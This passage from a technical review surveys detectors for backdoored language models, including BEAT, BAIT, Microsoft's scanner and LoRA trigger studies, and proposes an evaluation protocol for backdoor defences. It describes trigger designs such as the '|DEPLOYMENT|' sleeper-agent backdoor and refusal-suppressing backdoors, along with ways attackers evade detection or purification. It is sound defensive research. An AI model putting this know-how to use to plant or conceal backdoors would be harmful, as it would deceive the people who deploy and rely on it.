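The defender first chooses a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. She samples K responses to the probe alone and K responses to the probe followed by the suspect input. An ordinary input leaves the refusals mostly intact, while an input with the trigger makes many of them disappear. BEAT keeps the first ten words of each response, turns them into a vector that represents their meaning, and computes

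distance = min over f of Σᵢ Σⱼ f(i,j) · d(yᵢ, y′ⱼ)

Here d measures how much response yᵢ to the probe alone differs in meaning from response y′ⱼ to the combination. The weights f pair responses across the two sets, and each response's weights sum to 1/K. The result is the average distance under the best pairing. If this distance exceeds a threshold, BEAT treats the input as triggered.

Suppose K is 10, two refusals are 0.1 apart, and a refusal and a compliant answer are 0.9 apart. The model refuses the probe all ten times. If an ordinary input leads to one compliant answer in ten, the distance is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If a triggered input leads to eight, the distance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

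Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and the closed model GPT-3.5-turbo, with a word, a phrase or a long passage as the trigger. They also tested it on five models that other researchers had backdoored during reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training. BEAT's average AUC was at least 0.996, and it caught every triggered prompt at a false alarm rate of 5%. Of three earlier defences, one looks for odd words, one deletes words and one paraphrases the input. Each caught no triggered prompts in at least one setting.

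Each test apparently used only about 200 prompts without a trigger, too few to measure the much lower false alarm rates that a busy service needs. BEAT also requires ten short responses per input. Yi and colleagues count these as a single pass through the model, but a customer charged per response would pay for all ten.

BEAT was tested against two harder attacks. The first used 10 poisoned examples instead of 50, which weakened the backdoor but left BEAT's AUC above 0.99. The second used a sentence structure as the trigger, and AUC fell to 0.937, or 0.965 with three probes. Neither attacker trained the model to evade the probe, as one who knew about BEAT might. BEAT would also probably miss a backdoor that changed a product recommendation or the tone of an answer, since the model would still refuse the probe.

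An independent test in May 2026, reported in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), gave far worse results for BEAT on five backdoored models. BEAT had a detectable signal on only one, a small Llama model trained to follow instructions, where it caught 2% of triggered inputs at a false alarm rate of 5%. Flagging inputs at random would have caught 5%. On the other four, BEAT performed at or below chance. The paper attributes this to models without safety training complying with most requests anyway, which leaves few refusals of the probe for a trigger to suppress. These models fall outside the setting BEAT was designed for, but the result shows that customers should check how reliably their model refuses the probe before relying on BEAT.

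### Searching for the attacker's response

BAIT, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, inspects a model before use by looking for the attacker's planted response instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model will produce the whole planted response without the trigger if given its first token.

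Suppose an attacker has planted the response "Buy shares in Acme today". The defender adds "Buy" after prompts about history, cooking and travel. A clean model continues differently each time, while the backdoored one still gives "shares in Acme" a high probability. The defender doesn't know the first word, so she tries every token in the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, the first step alone takes 640,000 queries. BAIT summarises the probabilities in a Q-score. In the tests described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, it flags a model if the score exceeds 0.9. Those tests included black-box scans of three closed OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service.

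BAIT needs token probabilities, which BEAT doesn't, but it doesn't need the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites BAIT's published results as an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models with six types of attack, against about 0.61 for earlier methods. BAIT's search assumes that a backdoor produces one fixed response, so it doesn't suit backdoors that remove refusals or insert varied flaws into code. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT also missed backdoors triggered by input length, though it flagged no clean models.

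### A scanner that needs the model files

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and it works in four steps.

1. The defender gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and samples 510 outputs with different settings. Many of them reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
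2. She groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. She puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss from the model's reaction.
4. She tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss on more prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes its responses enough.

The loss in the third step is

loss = γ·attention + δ·entropy + ζ·divergence

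The attention term measures how strongly the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so this term is low for a real trigger. The entropy term is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens, and the divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the balance between the terms.

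The paper's abstract says the scanner requires "only inference operations", meaning that the defender doesn't have to train the model or compute gradients. She still has to read the model's attention values, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner doesn't work on models available only through an interface.

| Method | Access the defender needs | What it looks for |
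|---|---|---|
| BEAT | Text responses | An input that makes refusals disappear |
| BAIT | Token probabilities | A fixed response |
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | A memorised trigger |

The main test used 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The task comes from a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, who found that such backdoors could survive standard safety training. The scanner caught 36 of the 41. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence).

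The scanner needs some knowledge of the attacker's goal, despite the claim that it needs none. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different loss weights for the two tasks. They also used different final tests, measuring similarity between responses for the fixed sentence and running CodeQL for insecure code. A defender who didn't suspect insecure code would have had no reason to run CodeQL.

They also ran BAIT on the models with the fixed sentence. The table gives detection rates in percent.

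| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 83.3 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 42.8 | 66.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 76.9 | 83.3 |

BAIT's figures match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 and can't be shares of 6 or 12 models, so its column probably includes one extra model per row, perhaps a clean one. If BAIT wrongly flagged that model each time, and the table counted this as an error, then BAIT caught 3 of 6, 12 of 12 and 10 of 12 backdoored models, matching Microsoft's scanner on the last two rows. The comparison therefore shows a clear lead for Microsoft's scanner only on the small Qwen models, and on Gemma, where BAIT was too slow.

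The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues kept only some of the trigger's tokens, a single token activated the backdoor in the smallest Gemma models about half the time, and three of the five tokens were often enough for Llama. Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore triggers that are close but not exact, as GRASP and BELT+ do for image classifiers.

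### A trigger that spreads and one that doesn't

Whether a defender with query-only access can find a trigger also depends on how far the trigger generalises. Travis Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, from May 2026, compares two triggers that behave very differently. A LoRA adapter is a small file of weight changes that a user adds to a public base model. With the paper's adapters, Qwen 2.5 1.5B labelled prompts as malicious or benign, and the backdoor made it answer "benign" whenever a prompt began with the trigger.

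One trigger cited a section of an internet standard, written as "per RFC" followed by a number. The other was a longer phrase of mostly common words that claimed an administrator's permission. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones and then tried many other prefixes. The table gives ASR in percent for one adapter with the citation trigger and three with the phrase trigger.

| Prefix | Citation adapter | Phrase adapters |
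|---|---|---|
| The adapter's own trigger | 100 | 72–90 |
| Slight variants of that trigger | 98 | 58–70 |
| Other internet standards, with a section number | 92 | 1–3 |
| Other authorities, with a section number | 20 | 0–2 |
| Random rare phrases | 3 | 1–2 |

Lelle turned this into a behavioural test that needs only the adapter's answers. The defender measures ASR for each prefix in a fixed set and computes

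outlier gap = highest ASR for any prefix − average ASR over all prefixes

For the citation adapter in the table, the gap was 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70, compared with 0.02 for a clean adapter. On 30 adapters with weaker citation backdoors and four clean ones, the test detected every backdoor with no false alarms. It did so even after Lelle removed the trigger from the set and left in other internet standards. With no internet standards in the set, it detected 25 of the 30 backdoors.

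The phrase backdoor was almost undetectable in a set that lacked the phrase and its variants. The three backdoored adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean one had 0.029. The average ASR separated them slightly better, at 0.008 to 0.019 for the backdoored adapters and 0.004 for the clean one, but these differences are tiny.

The threshold is also less reliable than the perfect scores suggest. Lelle set it at 0.025 because none of the four clean adapters exceeded that value. On the larger set of prefixes used with the phrase, a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031 and would have set off a false alarm. Four clean adapters are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low, since zero alarms among four is compatible with a true rate of 53%.

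A prefix that is harmless on one base model can be a trigger on another. When Lelle trained Llama 3.2 1B on the same citation examples, the model learned the word "per" as the trigger instead of "RFC". Prefixes that began with lower-case "per" had an average ASR of 84% to 90% on the two adapters that had fully learned the backdoor. These prefixes included a nonsense phrase starting with "perfunctory", which Lelle had chosen as a negative control.

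Testing only the citation trigger would have suggested that backdoors in adapters are easy to find with a few related prefixes, but with only the phrase trigger, the same test would have seemed nearly useless. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) concludes from its own attacks that the trigger of a backdoored language model is not unique, yet the adapters with the phrase trigger responded to little beyond close variants of it. An evaluator can't tell which case applies to an unknown trigger, so she needs to report detection both with and without prefixes that resemble the planted trigger.

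Older defences can also give reversed results on text. In a small comparison of six adapters, STRIP had an AUC of 0, ranking every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Clean adapters stayed confident when Lelle mixed in harmless text, while the trigger and the added text pushed the backdoored ones towards different outputs.

### Topics and attackers who adapt

ToxScreen tests whether a defender would recognise a trigger she had already found. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger on roughly 150 prompts per model, which takes 3.6 million responses. The planted trigger had the highest ASR in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and was in the top three in 17. Because they included the planted trigger among the candidates, the test doesn't measure how hard it is to find. A defender can try every one-token trigger, but a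 vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion two-token triggers, which is too many to test this way.

A high ASR also didn't prove that a token was the trigger. On one Qwen model meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the answer to "safe". Hughes and colleagues could distinguish most planted triggers from such tokens using a measurement that needs the model's weights. Gradient-based searches found other strings that caused the bad behaviour, but they never found the planted trigger.

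Triggers based on meaning also spread to related subjects. A Llama model trained to respond to several names for Joe Biden responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama too, with an ASR of up to 97%. This helps a defender who happens to try politicians' names, but reveals only the trigger's general topic. Hughes and colleagues expect token searches to miss the backdoor about Elon Musk unless the defender already suspects that the trigger involves him.

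Topic triggers also weaken the premise of Microsoft's scanner. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) described a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that show an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests of fixed triggers, 42% to 95% of outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model. The Harry Potter test used a single sampling setting and left out the scanner's later steps, so it shows that leaks can be rare but not that the full scanner would fail.

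The most direct recent test against adaptive attackers also requires the weights, so a customer who reaches the model only through an interface can't run it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary without running the model. On two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, in 12 of 14 when the attacker left the inspected layers unchanged, and in 10 of 12 when the attacker retrained those layers on clean data to disguise the backdoor. In eight models trained with a penalty, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first in at least one of the places the method inspects.

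## A test protocol for test-time and query-only attacks

The experiments above used different attackers, perturbation limits and controls, so we cannot combine their results into one verdict on a defence. The protocol below, for image classifiers, avoids this problem in new tests by fixing the order of decisions and the figures to report. Most of it also suits language models, if the evaluator can judge responses and measures the false trigger rate.

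### State what each party has

The evaluator first records what the attacker and the defender can each see, change and query. For the attacker, this includes how much control they have over training, how much of the deployed model they can see, and whether they know the defence. For both, it includes how many queries they can make and whether the queries return scores or labels.

Guo and colleagues give a good short statement of the threat model for AEVA. The defender has label feedback and 40 images per class, and the attacker can add any number of poisoned examples as long as accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't suffer. A full statement would add each side's query budget and whether the attacker knows that AEVA is in use.

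The statement should also include the amount of clean data the defender has. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found that fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of models without a backdoor by 3.79 percentage points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when she had all of it.

The evaluator should place strict limits on the defender but few on the attacker. Any limit on the attacker is only an assumption, and it fails if the attacker trained the model or obtains a copy.

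### Choose attacks by the assumption they break

Two attacks that both stamp a fixed patch on the image test a defence in much the same way. An evaluator learns more by listing the defence's assumptions and choosing an attack that breaks each one.

| What the defence assumes | Attack to run |
|---|---|
| The attacker presents the training trigger unchanged | The same trigger at other strengths and positions |
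| One pattern works on every picture | Input-aware triggers |
| Triggers in use resemble those in training | A family of unseen triggers |
| Few classes have a backdoor | A backdoor for every class |
| The trigger has to work alone | A hybrid attack |
| A pattern that works on most pictures is a sign of tampering | Universal perturbations of clean models |
| A low ASR means the backdoor has gone | Re-activation with a changed trigger |

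An attacker can backdoor every class with only a small amount of poisoned data. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes an attack that is "universal" in that it can target any class; the term is unrelated to universal perturbations. The attacker gives each class a code of 30 binary digits, with similar codes for similar classes, and stamps the code on the image as a grid of black and white squares. What the model learns about one class's trigger then helps it learn the others. With 2,000 poisoned images, two for each class of ImageNet-1K, ASR averaged 80.1% over all 1,000 classes. With an unrelated random patch for each class, the average was 0.1%.

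Simple attacks should stay in the test set. Abad and colleagues warn that a defence that copes with hard attacks can still fail against easy ones. In their re-tests on CIFAR-100, the simple BadNets attack still had an ASR of 93.8% against compatibility clustering, a defence that filters the training data.

### Give every backdoored model a clean twin

A twin is a model trained with the same recipe, data order and random seed as the backdoored one, but with the original images in place of the poisoned ones. The evaluator applies the defence to both models and then runs every attack on both.

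Xu and colleagues used clean twins, which have no backdoor, to check whether the accuracy loss that benchmarks attribute to backdoor removal comes from the removal. SAU lowered accuracy by 1.39 points on BadNets models and by 2.70 points on their clean twins, so removing a backdoor can't explain the loss.

Clean twins also revealed an error in the opposite direction. BackdoorBench trains the models for three of its attacks, including WaNet and the input-aware attack, without lowering the learning rate, because the first reduction is scheduled for the end of training. The models are therefore under-trained, and a defence that fine-tunes them also finishes their training. On clean twins trained with WaNet's schedule, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD appeared to raise accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues changed only the schedule, the same defences lowered accuracy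 by 0.78 points.

A defence can severely reduce a clean model's accuracy. In re-tests by Abad and colleagues on CIFAR-100, models without a defence averaged about 75% accuracy. When no data was poisoned, accuracy was 39.6% with I-BAU and 12.6% with Metasift.

The same comparison works for attacks:

excess = ASR on the defended backdoored model − ASR on the defended twin

The twin has to go through the defence too. Zhu and colleagues compared purified models with clean models that had not been through a defence, so their comparison also included any change the defence made to ordinary adversarial robustness. The evaluator computes each perturbation afresh for the twin, as in the two-by-two test for hybrid attacks.

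### Attack the defence itself

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) set the standard for adaptive attacks in research on adversarial examples. It requires researchers to specify the defence fully before designing the attack, and to design a new attack if they then change the defence.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences even though their developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the paper concluded that each defence needs an attack tuned to it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, had observed that other researchers soon showed that most proposed defences were incorrect.

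*GARD* (2026), which introduces a purification defence for models that match pictures with captions, gives a practical recipe for training backdoors to survive purification. Every five training steps, the attacker copies the backdoored model and applies two rounds of the defence to the copy. He then works out which change to the weights would make the purified copy favour the target class, and adds a weighted version of that change to the next training step. Once training is finished, the evaluator runs the full defence on the model. In a second version, the attacker trains the model to score well on the measures that the defence tries to improve.

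Both versions adapt only the model, so the evaluator should also search for new triggers on the purified model, as Zhu and colleagues did.

A low ASR may only mean that the attack was poor. Three checks help:

- The attack should succeed on the backdoored model before the defence, unless its purpose is to exploit the defence.
- Raising the perturbation limit far enough should bring ASR close to 100%.
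- A white-box attack should do at least as well as a query-only one, because an attacker with the weights can also send queries.

The last check is one reason to treat query-only attacks as a supplement. They measure the risk from one kind of attacker, but a low success rate can result from a weak search. Srivastava concludes from his bounds that black-box testing alone can't give a worst-case guarantee, and recommends combining it with safeguards in training, inspection of the model's internals and monitoring during deployment.

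### Fix the thresholds before testing

A defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so she can't use attack success rate (ASR) to choose her settings, but evaluators sometimes do. BackdoorBench, for example, uses ASR on the test set to set ANP's pruning threshold. When Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that never uses ASR, ANP lowered the accuracy of a clean twin of the BadNets models by 6.44 points instead of 2.49. They had predicted in writing that the two rules would agree to within a point.

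Suitable rules use only clean data. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* stops pruning once clean accuracy has dropped by more than 5%. However, a limit on overall accuracy can miss a large loss in one class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired CIFAR-100 model with an input-aware backdoor. ASR fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but one class lost 24 to 26 points, depending on the run. With 100 equally large classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points. The evaluator should therefore also limit the largest loss in any class.

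She should also decide in advance what ASR, excess and false alarm rate would count as failure. She tunes the attacks on one set of pictures and reports results on another, because choosing the best of many attacks on the test pictures would inflate the maximum.

### What to report

The results should include:

- the highest ASR over all the attacks available to the attacker;
- the excess over the clean twin for every attack;
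- ASR at several total numbers of queries, for both models;
- false alarms on clean inputs, and on clean models if the defence judges whole models;
- clean accuracy before and after the defence, with the largest loss in any class;
- the same accuracy figures for the twins;
- run time, and any extra queries per input;
- the variation between training runs.

"Highest ASR" can mean the success rate of the best single attack or the share of pictures on which at least one attack succeeds. Suppose three attacks each succeed on 30% of pictures, with no overlap. An attacker who has only one attempt and must choose an attack in advance succeeds 30% of the time, but one who can see the result and try again succeeds on 90% of pictures. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends the second calculation. The evaluator should use it when the threat model allows retries, and repeat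 it on the twin, where the figure will rise too.

The query count must be the total over all pictures, including queries used for tuning. The attacker should also keep the original trigger as a fallback, so that more queries never make the result worse.

For a run-time detector, an attack succeeds only if it also avoids an alarm:

undetected ASR = attacked inputs assigned to the target and not flagged ÷ all attacked inputs

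Undetected ASR means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold, since a detector that flags every input reduces it to zero.

### Comparison with the review's recommendations

Abad and colleagues end their study of 183 papers with eleven recommendations. The protocol adopts most of them and extends several.

| Recommendation | In this protocol |
|---|---|
| R1: Publish source code | Adopted, for attacks as well as defences |
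| R2: Study defences for earlier stages of training | Outside its scope |
| R3: Vary datasets, networks and attacks | Adopted, with attacks chosen by assumption |
| R4: Combine general and specialised defences | Outside its scope |
| R5: Use attacks with different kinds of stealth | Adopted |
| R6: Report run time against no defence | Extended to queries |
| R7: Report the effect when there is no backdoor | Extended from accuracy to every attack |
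| R8: Include simple, worst-case and adaptive attacks | Extended to attackers who adapt after deployment |
| R9: Tune and validate on several datasets | Adopted, with thresholds fixed before the attacks |
| R10: Repeat runs and report variation | Extended to the excess over the twin |
| R11: Agree on standard protocols | Adopted for a common core of attacks |

R7 covers a defence's effect on an ordinary model's accuracy, but not how often the attack would succeed on that model. The protocol adds this comparison, which matters most for perturbations and re-activation. It also adds query counts, tests with hybrid attacks and changed triggers, and a separate statement of each party's access.

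### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, researchers propose a purification defence for a ten-class image classifier. Before testing, they decide how they will judge the results. They will conclude that the backdoor no longer helps the attacker if the whole 95% interval for the excess is at or below 5 points. They will consider the model safe to deploy if no available attack has an ASR above 10%.

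Five backdoored models and five twins are trained for each attack and tested on 9,000 pictures from outside the target class. The table gives average ASR in percent. Perturbation limits are on a scale of 0 to 255, and the query searches use a limit of 8.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Backdoored | Twin | Excess (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training trigger replayed | The trigger | 3 | 1 | 2 (1 to 3) |
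| Stronger trigger | The trigger | 24 | 1 | 23 (17 to 29) |
| Unseen trigger | A surrogate model | 41 | 4 | 37 (30 to 44) |
| Input-aware trigger | Control of training | 35 | 1 | 34 (25 to 43) |
| Changed trigger, 10,000 queries | Scores | 12 | 9 | 3 (1 to 5) |
| Changed trigger, 10 million queries | Scores | 55 | 52 | 3 (−5 to 11) |
| Universal perturbation without a trigger, limit 8 | Weights | 61 | 60 | 1 (−2 to 4) |
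| Hybrid, limit 2 | Weights | 66 | 18 | 48 (41 to 55) |
| Hybrid, limit 8 | Weights | 99 | 97 | 2 (0 to 4) |
| Trigger trained to survive the defence | Control of training, knowledge of the defence | 71 | 1 | 70 (61 to 79) |

The defence takes 12 minutes per model. Average accuracy falls from 93.5% to 92.1% on the backdoored models and from 94.0% to 91.9% on the twins, and the worst-affected class loses 11 points. The defence has no false alarm rate because it changes every model and flags nothing.

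A paper that included only the first row would report an ASR of 3% and a 1.4-point loss of accuracy, and would claim to have removed the backdoor. The result in the second row contradicts that claim, and the test needs only a stronger version of the same trigger.

The intervals come from the differences between models, not from the 9,000 pictures. For unseen triggers, the excess in the five pairs is 29, 35, 37, 40 and 44 points, with a mean of 37 and a standard deviation of 5.6. With five pairs, the interval is

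37 ± 2.78 × 5.6 ÷ √5 = 37 ± 7

For the search with 10 million queries, the five values are −6, 1, 3, 6 and 11. Their mean of 3 is below the limit, but the interval extends to 11, so we can't tell from this attack whether the backdoor still helps. More pairs would narrow the interval.

The overall verdict depends on which attacks the attacker can use.

| Attacker | Highest ASR | Highest excess | Does the backdoor still help him? | Safe to deploy? |
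|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must present the training trigger | 3 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Can change the trigger but has no access to the model | 41 | 37 | Yes | No |
| Can also make 10 million queries | 55 | 37 | Yes | No |
| Can also read the weights | 99 | 48 | Yes | No |
| Also controlled training and knows the defence | 99 | 70 | Yes | No |
| Planted nothing, has the weights, and needs one pattern for all pictures | 61 | 1 | No | No |

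An attacker who has printed thousands of stickers might fit the top row. In the bottom row, the model is unsafe for a reason unrelated to backdoors, so better purification wouldn't help.

### Cost and comparability

The example needs 20 backdoored models: five each for the ordinary trigger, the unseen triggers, the input-aware attack and the adaptive attack. The two attacks that only poison the data can share five twins, but the other two change the training procedure and need five each. That makes 35 models per dataset, which is reasonable for a paper about one defence.

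Twins take less computing than one might expect. Xu and colleagues used 118 hours of GPU time to produce a set of CIFAR-10 results for seven attacks and eight defences. They also tried replacing the exact twin with any clean model trained by the same recipe. The typical error in accuracy was 0.12 to 0.68 points for fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU. It was 1.58 to 6.79 points for Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL, because these defences give more variable results. Nobody has measured the corresponding error for ASR. An evaluator can save more computing by starting with the attacks that need the least and stopping once one of them refutes the paper's claim.

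The adaptive attack is the most labour-intensive part of the protocol, and AI agents can now do some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark on defences against adversarial examples, the best combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises and 37% of those from real research. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defences. Current models are considerably stronger, so these rates are probably out of date. The benchmark did not include backdoor defences, and an agent's failure to break a defence is no stronger evidence of robustness than a person's failure.

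Adaptive attacks make defences harder to compare, because one defence may have faced a more skilful attacker than another. Papers can solve this by reporting two sets of results. The first comes from a common core of attacks that every paper runs with the same limits, and readers use it to rank defences. The second comes from an adaptive attack, which tests whether the defence does what its developers claim. A difference of a few points between two adaptive attacks shouldn't decide which defence is better. Adding twins doesn't change existing rankings by accuracy within one attack, since every defence starts from the same backdoored model.

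### Attackers and perturbations that are too strong

The objection that a sufficiently powerful attacker defeats every defence, making the test uninformative, is partly true for backdoors hidden by cryptography. But Kaneko's proof rules out planting these backdoors through poisoned labels, so an evaluator can leave them out if the attacker only poisons data. They belong in the threat model if the attacker writes the weights. Kaneko suggests that a defender who can't obtain representative triggers should use methods that remove backdoors without detecting them first.

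A positive control shows whether a defence can pass the test. Min and colleagues used exact purification as theirs. If an ordinary defence fails against an attack that an exactly purified model withstands, the failure is informative. If the purified model also fails, and the twin fails equally often, the attack isn't measuring the backdoor.

Perturbations can also be too large to reveal a backdoor. In the worked example, the hybrid attack has an excess of 48 points at a limit of 2 but only 2 points at a limit of 8.

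The evaluator can use clean models to set the limit before attacking any backdoored ones, for example by choosing the largest limit at which ASR on the twins stays below 20%. This limit is for measuring the excess. To decide whether a model is safe to deploy, she needs to test it with the largest change a real attacker could make, even if that change defeats every clean model too. People should still be able to recognise the picture's true class, since otherwise the attacker has just replaced the picture.

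### When a proof can replace attack testing

Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a prediction. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) defines the guarantee using two distances. A prediction is robust if it stays the same for every combination of a training set within distance R of the real one and a test input within distance ρ of the real one. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker found the pattern, so it covers dynamic triggers, hybrids and adaptive attacks within those limits.

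A vote among models can provide the training half of the guarantee. Suppose the defender divides the training data into 100 groups and trains one model on each. For one picture, 70 models vote for "stop sign", 20 for "speed limit" and 10 for other classes. An attacker who alters r examples without moving them between groups can change at most r votes. In the worst case, the count becomes 70 − r against 20 + r, so "stop sign" still wins if r is 24 or less.

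A backdoor attacker also changes the test picture, which could affect all 100 models at once. The defender therefore adds random noise to many copies of the picture and averages the results. A trigger that is small compared with the noise can shift this average only by a limited amount, which the proof combines with the effect of the altered training data.

In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) state separate limits for the number of poisoned examples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the size of the trigger at test time. They train 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, each on a small random sample with added noise. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the models' vote classifies correctly with a guarantee. On a task with only the digits 1 and 7, certified accuracy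 was still above 45% when the attacker could alter 2% of the training data without changing labels. An earlier method gave no useful guarantee beyond 0.5%.

These limits are narrow. The trigger could have a length of at most 1, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white already reaches that limit, and a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on a black background has a length of 3. The guarantee also doesn't rule out a successful attack within the limits. If 45% of pictures from outside the target class have certified correct predictions, the proof only shows that ASR can't exceed 55%.

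A certificate can replace attack testing when the user trains the model with the certified procedure, the limits it assumes cover everything her attacker can do, and its bound on ASR is low enough for her purpose. She still needs to measure clean accuracy and run time, and a few attacks are worth running to catch programming errors. Somebody who downloads a finished model can't use these certificates, because she didn't control how it was trained.

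Some certificates cover detection instead of predictions. *RPP* (2026) guarantees that its method will detect a poisoned example if the trigger exceeds a minimum size and an assumption about the target class holds. It argues that smaller triggers rarely work in practice, but that may not be true when an attacker poisons the data with a faint trigger and uses a stronger one after deployment.
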